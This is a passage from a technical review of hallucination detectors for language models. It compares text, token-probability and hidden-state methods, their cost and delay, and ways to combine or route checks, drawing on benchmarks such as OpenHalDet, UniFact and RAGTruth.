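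This is consistent with deeper access improving the best score but not the average. The average is a poor guide because people deploy a particular detector, and because it depends on which methods the benchmark includes and how well they are implemented. For example, semantic entropy scored only 0.58 to 0.62 overall, compared with 0.75 to 0.79 in the studies described earlier. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and weighted each by the probability of the whole answer, apparently without adjusting for length. If two long answers have log-probabilities of −20 and −25, the first gets over 99% of the weight, and the entropy is close to zero even if the answers disagree. That may be why semantic entropy scored 0.50 to 0.55 on GSM8K, where answers are worked solutions. Correcting the weighting could raise the average for token-probability methods without requiring deeper access.

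There is better evidence that the best internal-state detectors are more accurate than the best text and probability detectors. The comparison includes more internal-state detectors, so their best score is more likely to be inflated by chance, but MIND and SAPLMA each beat every text and probability detector on all four smaller models.

The model's stated confidence is a weak signal in the 3B Llama model but a better one in the two larger models. On the seven datasets that all three models share, its AUROC is 0.61 for the 3B model, 0.68 for the 8B model and 0.71 for the 70B model, where it is the best of the text detectors. Three models from different releases don't establish a trend, but poor results for stated confidence in small models may not apply to large ones.

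### Where probes lead and where they do not

The advantage of using hidden states is clearest in tool use, where the model receives a request and a list of tools and must write the exact call that would carry out the request. In mathematics, the best level of access depends on the model. The figures are for the best detector at each level.

| Task and model | Text | Probabilities | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
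| Tool use, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Tool use, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Tool use, Qwen3 8B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Tool use, Qwen3 14B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 14B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Tool calls have a rigid format, so wrong ones may fail in a few recurring ways that a probe can learn from examples. This is a guess, because the benchmark includes no error analysis.

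Some of the other comparisons rest on very little data. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B, and the 95% confidence interval for SAPLMA's AUROC runs from 0.56 to 0.94. Li and colleagues also used the test answers to choose the direction of each score, so no AUROC in the benchmark is below 0.50. With 33 answers, a detector that gave random scores would average about 0.59 under this rule. TriviaQA has 1,964 test answers, so its results are much more precise. MIND scored 0.86 on it, one version of SelfCheckGPT 0.85 and perplexity 0.83, so the best probe had only a small advantage over perplexity, which takes almost no extra computation.

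### Access or supervision?

SAPLMA and MIND had an advantage besides access to hidden states. Li and colleagues trained them on labelled answers from 60% of each dataset and tested them on another 20% of the same dataset. They did the same with PRISM, which adds a prompt to make the hidden states more informative, and with the benchmark's version of semantic entropy probes. None of the text or probability detectors learned from labels.

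EigenScore is the only internal detector in the benchmark that needs no labels for training. It scored 0.61 to 0.65 on the four smaller models, below both the best text detector and the best probability detector on each. CCS and HaloScope, which use labels only to choose a direction or a few settings, scored 0.57 to 0.61. Internal detectors other than fully supervised probes therefore did not beat the best detectors that use only text or token probabilities.

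Training on labels doesn't guarantee a high score either. ICR Probe, which tracks how hidden states change between layers, was trained on the same labels and scored only 0.59 to 0.61. The top scores come from combining labels with a suitable choice of hidden states, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects. Separating them would require training a text classifier and a token-probability classifier on the same labels. The argument that deeper access can't hurt is about ideal detectors, so it doesn't settle the question.

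Shapiro and colleagues ran part of that comparison and found that HALT beat a text classifier trained on the same answers, but they didn't include a probe.

Supervision also doesn't require access to the model that wrote the answer. Wilson and Akrout, whose detector reads a second model's hidden states, fit two linear rules for predicting each token's state from the previous one, using correct responses for one rule and hallucinated responses for the other. For a new response, they compute

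$$\Delta\mathcal{E} = \text{error of the hallucinated rule} - \text{error of the correct rule}$$

and flag the response if the result is below a threshold. The smallest second model they used has only 30 million parameters. For HaluEval summaries they fitted the rules on 2,000 entries and tested them on 8,000.

Training and testing on the same dataset also favors probes. Someone with plenty of labels from their own users might get similar results, but the transfer experiments described earlier suggest that a probe trained elsewhere would do worse.

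### Labels that reward long answers

Better labels can change which level appears most accurate. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three question sets. They labelled the answers twice, once with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and once with GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the meaning was correct.

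To compare these labels with human judgment, they had three people check 200 answers, deliberately including many on which the two methods disagreed. Measured against the human labels, the language model's labels had an F1 of 0.83 and the ROUGE labels 0.57. Both methods identified 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for the language model. Because the sample included so many disagreements, these figures exaggerate the difference between the methods on ordinary answers.

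The table shows AUROC averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, model labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

EigenScore, an internal-state method, does better than semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE labels but worse on both with the better labels, so a researcher who used only ROUGE would have ranked the two methods in the opposite order.

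The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC, for perplexity on one set of questions with Mistral. The score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the paper divides the difference by the lower score. The usual calculation divides by the starting score and gives a drop of 31%. The paper's statement that all methods suffer steep drops is too strong, because some scores rose under the better labels.

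Answer length explains part of the problem. ROUGE almost always gives answers of over 100 tokens a low score, even if they are correct. EigenScore tends to rise with length, with a correlation of 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. A detector can therefore do well on ROUGE labels by flagging long answers. When Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding facts, AUROC on one set of questions rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

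Length is also a real signal, because wrong answers tended to be longer even under the better labels. With worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore and 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* avoids the problem with ROUGE by using GPT-4o-mini's labels, but it has no length baseline, so length may account for part of some detectors' scores.

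### A stronger model that sees only the output

All the internal detectors in these comparisons read the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. A much stronger model may encode more information about the subject, which can matter more for detection than access to those states. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about images in steps. Some steps describe the image, such as "Solution A has 5 solute particles", and the detector has to classify each description as right or wrong.

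| Detector | F1 on unfaithful steps |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the image and the text | 97.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, asked to check its own steps | 30.8% |
| SAPLMA | 25.4% |
| HaloScope | 14.9% |
| Nearest neighbours among the hidden states | 8.9% |

The gap is very large, but the comparison is flawed. The labels treated as correct came from Claude 4 Sonnet, a model closely related to the winning detector, so the 97.8% mostly measures how often one Claude model agrees with another. When two people counted the unfaithful steps in each of 300 answers, the two Claude models' counts had correlations of only 0.66 and 0.69 with theirs.

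The internal detectors were also at a disadvantage. Uppaal and colleagues trained them on only the first two steps of each chain, because longer chains were rare. In a separate test, a probe trained this way lost about 10 points of AUROC on later steps.

The published scores also seem inconsistent with each other. A detector's F1 scores on unfaithful and faithful steps together limit what share of its test steps could have been unfaithful. Claude's scores imply a share of at least 38%, and HaloScope's imply at most 17%. Unless the scores are averages over several tests, the two detectors were tested on different mixes of steps.

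A second experiment gives better support for using the stronger model. Uppaal and colleagues gave ThinkLite-VL questions from another image benchmark and had it rewrite every step that a detector flagged. Before any rewriting, 8.4% of its descriptions were unfaithful. The share fell to 6.5% when ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps, 2.1% when the open model Qwen2.5-VL 72B checked them, and 1.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 4 Sonnet judged these results too, which could have favored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Qwen2.5-VL 72B, from another company, did almost as well.

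This agrees with Azaria and Mitchell's test, in which GPT-4 outperformed SAPLMA on OPT's sentences when given only the text. It is weaker evidence about the strongest current models, because a much stronger model to judge them may not exist.

### What each detector costs

A detector's cost can include any of the following:

- Extra generations, when the model has to write more text. Sampled consistency needs several new answers, and stated confidence needs a few words.
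- Extra forward passes, when a model reads a finished answer without writing anything. This is much cheaper than generating the same number of tokens one at a time.
- Retrieval, when the detector searches for evidence.
- Judge calls, when another language model gives a verdict. FActScore would need two calls to split the two-sentence biography of Marie Curie into claims, then eight retrievals and eight more calls to check them.
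- Labelling, which is a fixed cost for each training set.
- Retraining when the model changes. A probe then needs new hidden states and new labels, while a text checker can stay in place, although its accuracy may change.

Li and colleagues measured the first two kinds of overhead. They ran the detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, using Llama 3.2 3B and one Nvidia H800 processor. The table doesn't count generating the original answer. "Scoring time" is the time the detector takes once it has its inputs.

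| Detector | Seconds per 100 answers | Extra tokens per answer | Scoring time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 | 0.06 ms |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 | 0.8 ms |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 3 | 0.05 ms |
| MIND | 84.3 | 0 | 4 ms |
| P(True) | 173.9 | 68 | 0.2 ms |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 441.1 | 224 | 51 ms |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 224 | 74 ms |

Sampling takes almost 100 times as long as perplexity or SAPLMA, and nearly all of that time is spent generating text. P(True) is slow here because the model wrote an average of 68 tokens when asked for its verdict. Reading only the probability of "True" as the next token would be far faster.

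The full results list 5.1 seconds for SAR, but that probably leaves out the time needed to generate samples, because SAR uses the same five samples as semantic entropy. They list 453 seconds for the semantic entropy probe, but that includes generating samples, which the probe no longer needs once trained. It then takes under a millisecond.

SAPLMA may improve with more labelled examples. The same experiment used at most 100 examples per dataset, which left about 60 for training, and SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58. In the full benchmark, it averaged 0.72 on the same four datasets. However, perplexity, which needs no training, fell from 0.77 in the small run to 0.67 in the full one. With so few test answers, chance could explain much of either change.

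No detector in *OpenHalDet* searches for evidence or calls an outside judge, so the benchmark does not measure the cost of claim verification. Its cost figures also leave out labelling, so they understate the cost of probes for anyone who doesn't already have labelled data.

### Average cost and the delay a user feels

A detector can use much more computation without adding much delay. The sampled answers in the cost experiment averaged 45 tokens and took about 0.9 seconds each, so generating five of them one after another takes over four seconds. But the samples depend only on the prompt, and with enough hardware the system can generate them alongside the original answer. They would all finish at about the same time, and comparing them would add less than a tenth of a second to the user's wait. In both cases, the total computation is about six times that of a single answer.

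Methods that examine the answer itself can't start so early. P(True) needs the complete answer and added about 1.7 seconds in the experiment. A claim verifier can start once the first claim is complete, but then has to wait for searches and verdicts. A probe can start early because the model's internal states already exist, and scoring them takes a few milliseconds at most.

The average delay is also misleading when a system checks only some answers. If a ten-second check runs on one answer in ten, the average delay is one second, but each user whose answer is checked waits ten seconds.

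The delay also depends on when the system shows the answer. If the answer appears as the model writes it, a later check doesn't slow it down, but the user may read a false claim before the warning arrives. If the system holds back the answer until the check is complete, the user has to wait for both the writing and the check.

### What providers return

The provider of a closed model decides whether customers can see token probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only when the "reasoning effort" setting is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers can't get token probabilities from those two models.

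The restriction predates GPT-6. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the discussion *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some probabilities.

Where token probabilities are available, OpenAI's interface returns them only on request, giving the log-probability of each token in the answer and of a limited number of alternatives. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives the limit as five, but in a later forum discussion, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a working request for 20 per position from GPT-4.1 nano. Twenty is enough for a detector like HALT, but not for calculating the exact entropy over the whole vocabulary.

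A developer could switch to GPT-6 Luna without reasoning to get token probabilities, but the model may then make more mistakes, which better detection would have to make up for. While reasoning is on, the same rules also prevent developers from setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. They can still send the same question several times and compare the answers, but they can't adjust how much the answers vary.

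Other providers set their own limits, which can change with each model. The table shows what people in different positions can use.

| Position | Text | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with only a finished document | Claim verification, judges, entailment models | From an observer model | From an observer model |
| Developer using GPT-6 Astra | All of these, plus sampling and stated confidence | From an observer model | From an observer model |
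| Developer using GPT-6 Luna without reasoning | The same | The model's own, for the leading candidates | From an observer model |
| Anyone running an open model | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| The provider of a closed model | Everything | Everything | Everything |

An observer model's signals reflect its own knowledge, though, and may not show where the original model was unsure. A provider could also run a probe on its closed model and return only the risk score, so customers could use a detector that relies on the model's internal states without having access to them.

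## Combining checks from several levels

Detectors at different levels tend to miss different errors, so two of them may catch more than either does alone. Suppose each of two detectors catches 70% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the system flags an answer whenever either detector does, it catches 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% of hallucinated answers but wrongly flags 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of correct ones. If it flags an answer only when both detectors do, it catches 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of correct ones.

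Two detectors that err on exactly the same answers gain nothing from either rule. Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between.

| Correlation between errors | Flag if either does: caught, false alarms | Flag if both do: caught, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91%, 19% | 49%, 1% |
| 0.5 | 80.5%, 14.5% | 59.5%, 5.5% |
| 1 | 70%, 10% | 70%, 10% |

The correlation here is measured separately among hallucinated answers and among correct ones. Over all answers together, two good detectors should agree often, because the scores of both depend on whether the answer is correct. A low overall correlation can mean that the detectors are weak. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) combined token entropy with a measure of how similar a question is to others in the collection. The two signals had a correlation of only 0.12 on 401 questions, but combining them gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54, barely above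 the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Combining scores instead of verdicts

The 91% overstates the benefit of adding a second detector, because one detector would also catch more if we lowered its threshold until it wrongly flagged 19% of correct answers. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for hallucinated answers and one for correct ones, it would then catch about 82% of hallucinations. At that false alarm rate, the second detector adds about nine percentage points rather than 21.

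Combining verdicts also discards information, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "flagged". Averaging the two checks' scores keeps that difference. In the same example, the average would catch about 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 10% of correct ones.

For independent detectors with bell-shaped scores, the best weighted sum has an AUROC $A$ given by

$$\Phi^{-1}(A)^2 = \Phi^{-1}(A_1)^2 + \Phi^{-1}(A_2)^2$$

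where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the separate AUROCs and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Each detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.90, which corresponds to $z = 1.28$. Together they have $z = \sqrt{1.28^2 + 1.28^2} = 1.81$, or an AUROC of 0.96. Real scores are rarely bell-shaped, but the formula is a useful yardstick. A pair that falls far short of it probably makes many of the same mistakes.

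### Model signals and outside evidence

Su and colleagues built a framework called UniFact to compare detectors that use a model's own signals with verifiers that search for evidence. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B both answered 500 questions from each of six sets. A larger model labelled the answers using the reference answers and supporting documents, and human annotators agreed with 97% of its "hallucination" labels. The researchers then ran 13 detectors based on entropy, sampling or hidden states, and four verifiers that retrieve Wikipedia passages.

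When one method in a pair misjudged an answer, the other was right 63% of the time if the two came from different families, and about 50% of the time if they came from the same family. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing each method's overall accuracy, because a method with 63% accuracy would be right on 63% of another method's errors if their errors were independent.

The paper also reports, on average, how often exactly one method in a pair is right and how much accuracy would improve if a system always knew which method to trust. These averages allow a rough estimate of the correction rate that independent errors would produce. A pair that matched all the cross-family averages would have accuracies of 74% and 60%, and independent errors would give it a correction rate of 67%, close to the actual 63%. For two methods that use the model's own signals, the same calculation gives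 69%, well above the actual 50%. Errors seem to overlap heavily within a family and only slightly across families.

The simplest way to combine two checks is to put their scores on a common scale and average them. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a language model that checked Llama's answers against retrieved passages had an AUROC of 0.754. Length-normalised entropy had an AUROC of 0.737, and the average of the two scores had 0.822. Two independent detectors with these AUROCs would be expected to reach 0.825 together, so these two made largely different mistakes.

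Su and colleagues also tested a system that falls back on entropy when the search fails:

1. It searches Wikipedia using the question and the answer.
2. A language model judges whether the passages support the answer, contradict it or contain too little information.
3. If the judgment is "supported" or "contradicted", the system accepts it. Otherwise it uses the entropy score.

Without the fallback, a verifier can guess when it has no relevant evidence. In one case, a model named the wrong composers for the theme of the television series *S.W.A.T.*, and the verifier accepted the answer when its search found nothing relevant. It rejected the same answer when the search found the right composer. The fallback helps only if the verifier detects that its evidence is insufficient.

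The table compares AUROC for the best of the 17 single methods, the fallback system, and the best of the five combinations tested. The fallback system is one of those five combinations.

| Questions | Llama: best single | Llama: fallback | Llama: best combination | Qwen: best single | Qwen: fallback | Qwen: best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.721 | 0.496 | 0.724 |
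| Comparisons (2WikiMultihopQA) | 0.781 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.729 |
| Comparisons (HotpotQA) | 0.754 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.769 | 0.749 | 0.823 |
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.788 | 0.822 | 0.747 | 0.757 | 0.803 |
| PopQA | 0.826 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| TriviaQA | 0.767 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.812 | 0.818 | 0.860 |

The paper concludes that combinations "consistently" do best, which is a little too strong. No combination beat the best single method on Qwen's answers to PopQA or to the 2WikiMultihopQA comparison questions. But with 500 questions per set, chance can move an AUROC by about 0.02, so the best combination and the best single method could be equally good in both cases.

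The bigger problem is that nobody knows in advance which method will do best in each cell, so a fairer test compares the fallback system with one method used in all twelve. The fallback system averages 0.758, while the single method with the highest average, a fine-tuned BERT verifier, scores 0.690. This difference is better evidence for combining methods than the number of cells won.

Averaging two checks with equal weights does harm when one of them is weak. On Llama's answers to the 2WikiMultihopQA comparison questions, the verifier scored 0.571 and entropy scored 0.765, but their average scored 0.690. On Qwen's answers to the two-step questions, both checks were close to guessing, and so was the fallback system built from them. MIND, a hidden-state detector, had an AUROC of 0.721 on the same answers, so a different fallback could have worked.

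### Observer models and span classifiers

Rathmayr and colleagues combined the larger LettuceDetect model, a span classifier, with a probe on an observer model's hidden states. Both detectors read the source, the question and the finished answer. On RAGTruth, the span classifier had an AUROC of 0.864, the probe on Qwen2.5 14B had 0.894, and a weighted average of the two had 0.924.

The span classifier and the probe do better on different tasks. On descriptions written from structured data, where an error is often a word that does not appear in the source, the span classifier scored 0.897 and the probe 0.880. On summaries, the span classifier scored 0.746 and the probe 0.838. Averaging the two also reduced expected calibration error to 0.037, from 0.101 for the span classifier and 0.073 for the probe.

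Rathmayr and colleagues used the test answers to choose the weights, 0.45 for the span classifier and 0.55 for the probe. Compared with equal weights, these leave AUROC unchanged to three decimals but raise F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 from 0.804 to 0.820. The span classifier alone had an F1 of 0.792.

The pooled AUROC also somewhat overstates how well a detector works. The hallucination rates of RAGTruth's six models range from 9% to 56%, so a detector can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher scores to answers from the models that hallucinate more. When the researchers calculated AUROC separately for each model, the combination averaged 0.896, still well above the span classifier's 0.826 and the probe's 0.857.

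To test the probe on an unfamiliar model, the researchers retrained it without the answers from one of the six models, then ran it on those answers. AUROC barely changed, and they estimate that it falls by at most about 0.02 on an unfamiliar model. But all six models date from 2023, and newer ones may make subtler errors.

Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that probes a model other than the one that wrote the answer. Itkin cites at least two earlier examples, including a 2025 paper with "observer model" in its title.

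The combination's weak point is its threshold. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 hallucinated in about 10% of their answers. The combination still ranked these models' answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.858, but at the default threshold its F1 fell to between 0.56 and 0.58, and the probe's to about 0.40. Anyone who deploys the combination should therefore reset the threshold on their own traffic.

Speed depends mostly on the observer. On an Nvidia A100 processor, the span classifier takes 81 milliseconds per answer, and the observer takes 60 with 3 billion parameters or 198 with 14 billion. In theory, running both at once takes only as long as the slower one, but when the researchers tried this on two processors in one machine, it took 1.33 times as long. At that ratio, the classifier and the larger observer would need about 263 milliseconds, only slightly less than the 279 they need one after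 the other. The smaller observer seems the better choice, since combining it with the classifier still gives an AUROC of 0.915.

### Learning how to combine

Instead of fixing the weights, a developer can train a small model to combine the scores, a method called stacking. The training data need some care. A probe can score almost perfectly on the answers it was trained on, so a combiner trained on the same answers would learn to trust it too much. The usual solution takes three steps:

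1. Split the labelled answers into five parts. Train each detector on four parts and score the fifth, until every answer has a score from a detector that never saw it.
2. Train a logistic regression on these scores to predict the labels.
3. Retrain the detectors on all the labelled answers, and use the logistic regression to combine their scores on new ones.

Tong and colleagues used stacking to combine their prompt-perturbation detector with SelfCheckGPT on GSM8K's mathematics problems. For Llama, the separate AUROCs were 0.732 and 0.783, and the combination reached 0.821. Combining perturbation with a hidden-state probe helped much less, raising AUROC from 0.736 to 0.747. On ScientistQA, adding SelfCheckGPT to perturbation gave no gain, possibly because context distraction is common there and tends to produce the same error in every sample.

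Itkin's detector combines signals earlier, by feeding 33 features of each word into one model. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.641. A logistic regression reached 0.702 with the text features alone and 0.730 with all 33. Adding attention features helped more. On answers from open models, Itkin's recurrent network scored 0.819 with the original features, 0.838 with attention features alone, taken from a 14-billion-parameter observer model, and 0.866 with both.

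The same approach works on speech recognition, where a hallucination is fluent text with no basis in the audio. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, studied 3,611 transcriptions by Whisper large v3, of which about 24% contained hallucinations. A classifier based on text measures had an AUROC of 0.878, and one that read Whisper's hidden states had 0.850. Stacking the two classifiers raised AUROC to 0.900 and F1 from 0.628 to 0.683. The improvement in F1 came entirely from precision, as the combination caught 66% of the hallucinations and the text classifier alone caught 74%.

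This combination is useful for research but not in deployment, because many of its text measures compare the output with a correct human transcript, and anyone who has that transcript does not need a detector. Without the transcript, the text classifier's F1 fell to 0.377.

Jasiński and colleagues also counted how often three detectors succeeded or failed together. The third was a language model used as a judge. All three missed the same 12% of the hallucinations. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been only about 4%. Most of the shared misses were single inserted words such as "was" or "The", which are impossible to identify without hearing the audio. A fourth detector with the same inputs would probably miss them too.

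The table applies the yardstick for independent detectors to these experiments.

| Source and pair | Separate AUROCs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues: search-based verifier and entropy (Natural Questions, Llama) | 0.754, 0.737 | 0.82 | 0.822 |
| Tong and colleagues: SelfCheckGPT and perturbation | 0.783, 0.732 | 0.84 | 0.821 |
| Tong and colleagues: probe and perturbation | 0.736, 0.732 | 0.81 | 0.747 |
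| Rathmayr and colleagues: span classifier and observer probe | 0.864, 0.894 | 0.95 | 0.924 |
| Itkin: attention and the original features | 0.838, 0.819 | 0.91 | 0.866 |
| Jasiński and colleagues: text measures and hidden states | 0.878, 0.850 | 0.94 | 0.900 |

The two pairs that are closest to independent use quite different information, such as a search and token probabilities. In the other four, both detectors learned from the same labels. Six pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the Natural Questions result is one of the largest gains in UniFact. Still, the pattern suggests choosing a second detector that differs more from the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

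### Why some ensembles gain nothing

An old result about averages explains why disagreement between detectors helps. Let $y$ be 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, let $f_i$ be the score from detector $i$, and let $\bar{f}$ be their average with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. Then

$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \sum_i w_i (f_i - y)^2 - \sum_i w_i (f_i - \bar{f})^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the average score. The first term on the right is the detectors' average squared error, and the second is how much they disagree. Suppose an answer is hallucinated and two equally weighted detectors give it 0.9 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. Their disagreement is 0.09, so the combined score, 0.6, has a squared error of 0.16. That is lower than the detectors' average error but much higher than the first detector's. Averaging is guaranteed only to match or beat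 the detectors' average error, so the best detector may do better alone.

*Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) cites this result to explain why an ensemble of two detectors did not help on validation data. The task was to mark which characters in image descriptions were hallucinated, scored by rank correlation with human markings. One detector was a classifier built on the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter observer model, and the other was a judge model with about 400 billion parameters. On validation data, the classifier scored 0.467 alone and the ensemble scored 0.470. The judge added no useful information because it scored only 0.287, the same as a detector that never flagged anything. On the hidden test set, the judge scored 0.355 and the ensemble beat the classifier by 0.031.

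Schwartz suspects that the validation labels were noisier than the test labels. If so, a developer who relied on validation data would have discarded a useful ensemble. The ensemble's score also depended heavily on its weights. In one validation test, the small detector scored 0.457 alone, while the ensemble scored 0.462 when that detector had 80% of the weight and 0.330 when the weights were equal.

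Adding signals from the same level can also make detection worse. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) trained a separate detector on every layer's hidden state and every attention head in models that answer questions about images, then combined the best ones. Adding attention heads to an ensemble of hidden-state detectors raised AUROC in two of six tests and lowered it in four, though most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Part of the problem may be that the method picks from hundreds of attention heads using two small sets of answers, and some heads will do well on those by luck.

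Finally, a simple signal may contain most of the useful information in a more complicated one. Liu found that response length detected wrong answers on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.849. Adding four entropy measures gave 0.844.

### Routing only some answers to a slower check

Averaging requires every detector to score every answer, which is expensive if one of them has to search the web. Routing saves money by running a fast check on everything and a slow check only on the answers that look suspicious. If the fast check costs $c_1$ per answer, the slow one costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of answers goes on to the slow one, the average cost is

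$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Suppose the fast check takes 60 milliseconds and the slow one, which runs on 20% of answers, takes 3 seconds. The average delay is 60 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 660 milliseconds, but 80% of answers are delayed by 60 milliseconds and the rest by just over 3 seconds.

Routing also limits how many errors the system can catch, because the slow check runs only on answers that the fast check forwards. If the fast check forwards 90% of hallucinated answers and the slow one catches 80% of those, the system catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all hallucinated answers, but it raises far fewer false alarms. The table assumes 1,000 answers with 50 hallucinations, and a slow check that wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers it receives.

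| | Slow check on every answer | Fast check first |
|---|---|---|
| Slow checks run | 1,000 | 200 |
| Hallucinated answers caught | 40 | 36 |
| Correct answers flagged | 95 | 16 |
| Precision | 30% | 70% |
| Average delay | 3 seconds | 0.66 seconds |

The improvement in precision depends on the two checks making independent errors. If both checks flag the same correct answers, most of the 95 false alarms will remain.

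The number of slow checks also has to match how common hallucinations are. If 350 of the 1,000 answers were hallucinated, 200 slow checks could cover at most 57% of the hallucinations, however good the fast check was.

Routing can do worse than averaging. Rathmayr and colleagues tested a router that kept the first-stage score when it was below 0.09 or above 0.79 and otherwise replaced it with the probe's score. AUROC was 0.019 to 0.029 higher than with the span classifier alone, but the best achievable F1 was 0.026 to 0.042 lower. They attribute the lower F1 to mixing two kinds of score. Most answers that keep their first-stage score have scores near zero, while the rest have probe scores spread across the middle, so no single threshold suits both groups.

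That explanation seems incomplete. Any threshold between 0.09 and 0.79 treats the settled answers identically, so the threshold could be tuned to suit the probe. The router's first stage also used extra features, such as word overlap, that the averaging experiment did not, and these may account for some of the loss. A more general drawback is that the router discards the first score of any answer it forwards for a second check. Averaging the two scores for forwarded answers would avoid this.

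Some routers decide from the question alone whether to check an answer. HaluGate, part of the system described in *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), skips the 40% to 60% of queries that it classifies as not needing a factual check. For the rest, one model marks suspicious spans in the answer, and an entailment model then sorts them into contradicted and unsupported. This saves computation, but the queries HaluGate is designed to skip include code generation, and code can also contain hallucinations, such as calls to functions that don't exist.

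Other routers use a score of the answer that takes very little compute. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes one that compares words in the answer with a reference table of word ranks. On a benchmark of summaries, sending 10% of inputs to a more compute-intensive detector kept most of that detector's accuracy. The tradeoff between compute and accuracy worsened rapidly when the router sent more.

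The most serious risk is that the operator can't see what the first stage misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied a system in which a small model answers mathematics problems, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and a larger model replaces the rejected ones. A verifier that used little compute accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model, probably because a better model makes more convincing mistakes. A first-stage check may therefore get worse as the model it monitors improves.

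On harder problems, a stronger verifier accepted only about 5% of wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong. It therefore rejected about 15% of the correct answers, which eliminated much of the intended saving.

In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the small model on corrections of its rejected answers, and the model got worse. The error rate measured with the verifier stayed near 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. To detect errors the verifier misses, an operator can send a random sample of accepted answers to a person or an independent check. The sample has to be fairly large. In the routing example above, only five of the 800 answers that skip the slow check are hallucinated, so a sample of 200 would contain about one.

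### Workable arrangements

Someone who uses a closed model to answer questions from supplied documents can average the scores of a span classifier and a probe on a small observer model. Neither needs access to the closed model, and by the timings above, the two together should take a little over a tenth of a second. The training labels should come from similar answers paired with their documents. Probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on at least 100,000 question-answer pairs without documents reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, although these probes also differed in other ways. For flagged answers, an entailment model can check whether the document contradicts the claim or merely omits it. None of these checks detects errors in the documents themselves.

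A closed model without documents is the hardest case. If a search is practical, the fallback system from UniFact is a reasonable starting point, but it needs a substitute for entropy when the provider returns no token probabilities. Sampling several answers is of little use for some models because the answers often don't vary. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from Qwen3 14B and found that all ten were essentially the same for 40% of the questions. That share depends heavily on the definition of "the same" and on the model. On a subset of 200 questions, it was 28.5% for Qwen3 14B and 1% for Mistral 7B.

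A developer can measure how often a model's answers agree without any labels, by sampling ten answers to each of a few hundred typical questions and counting the questions on which all ten match. If they match on most questions, including difficult ones, the money for repeated sampling is better spent on searches or on comparing the model's answers with those of a different model.

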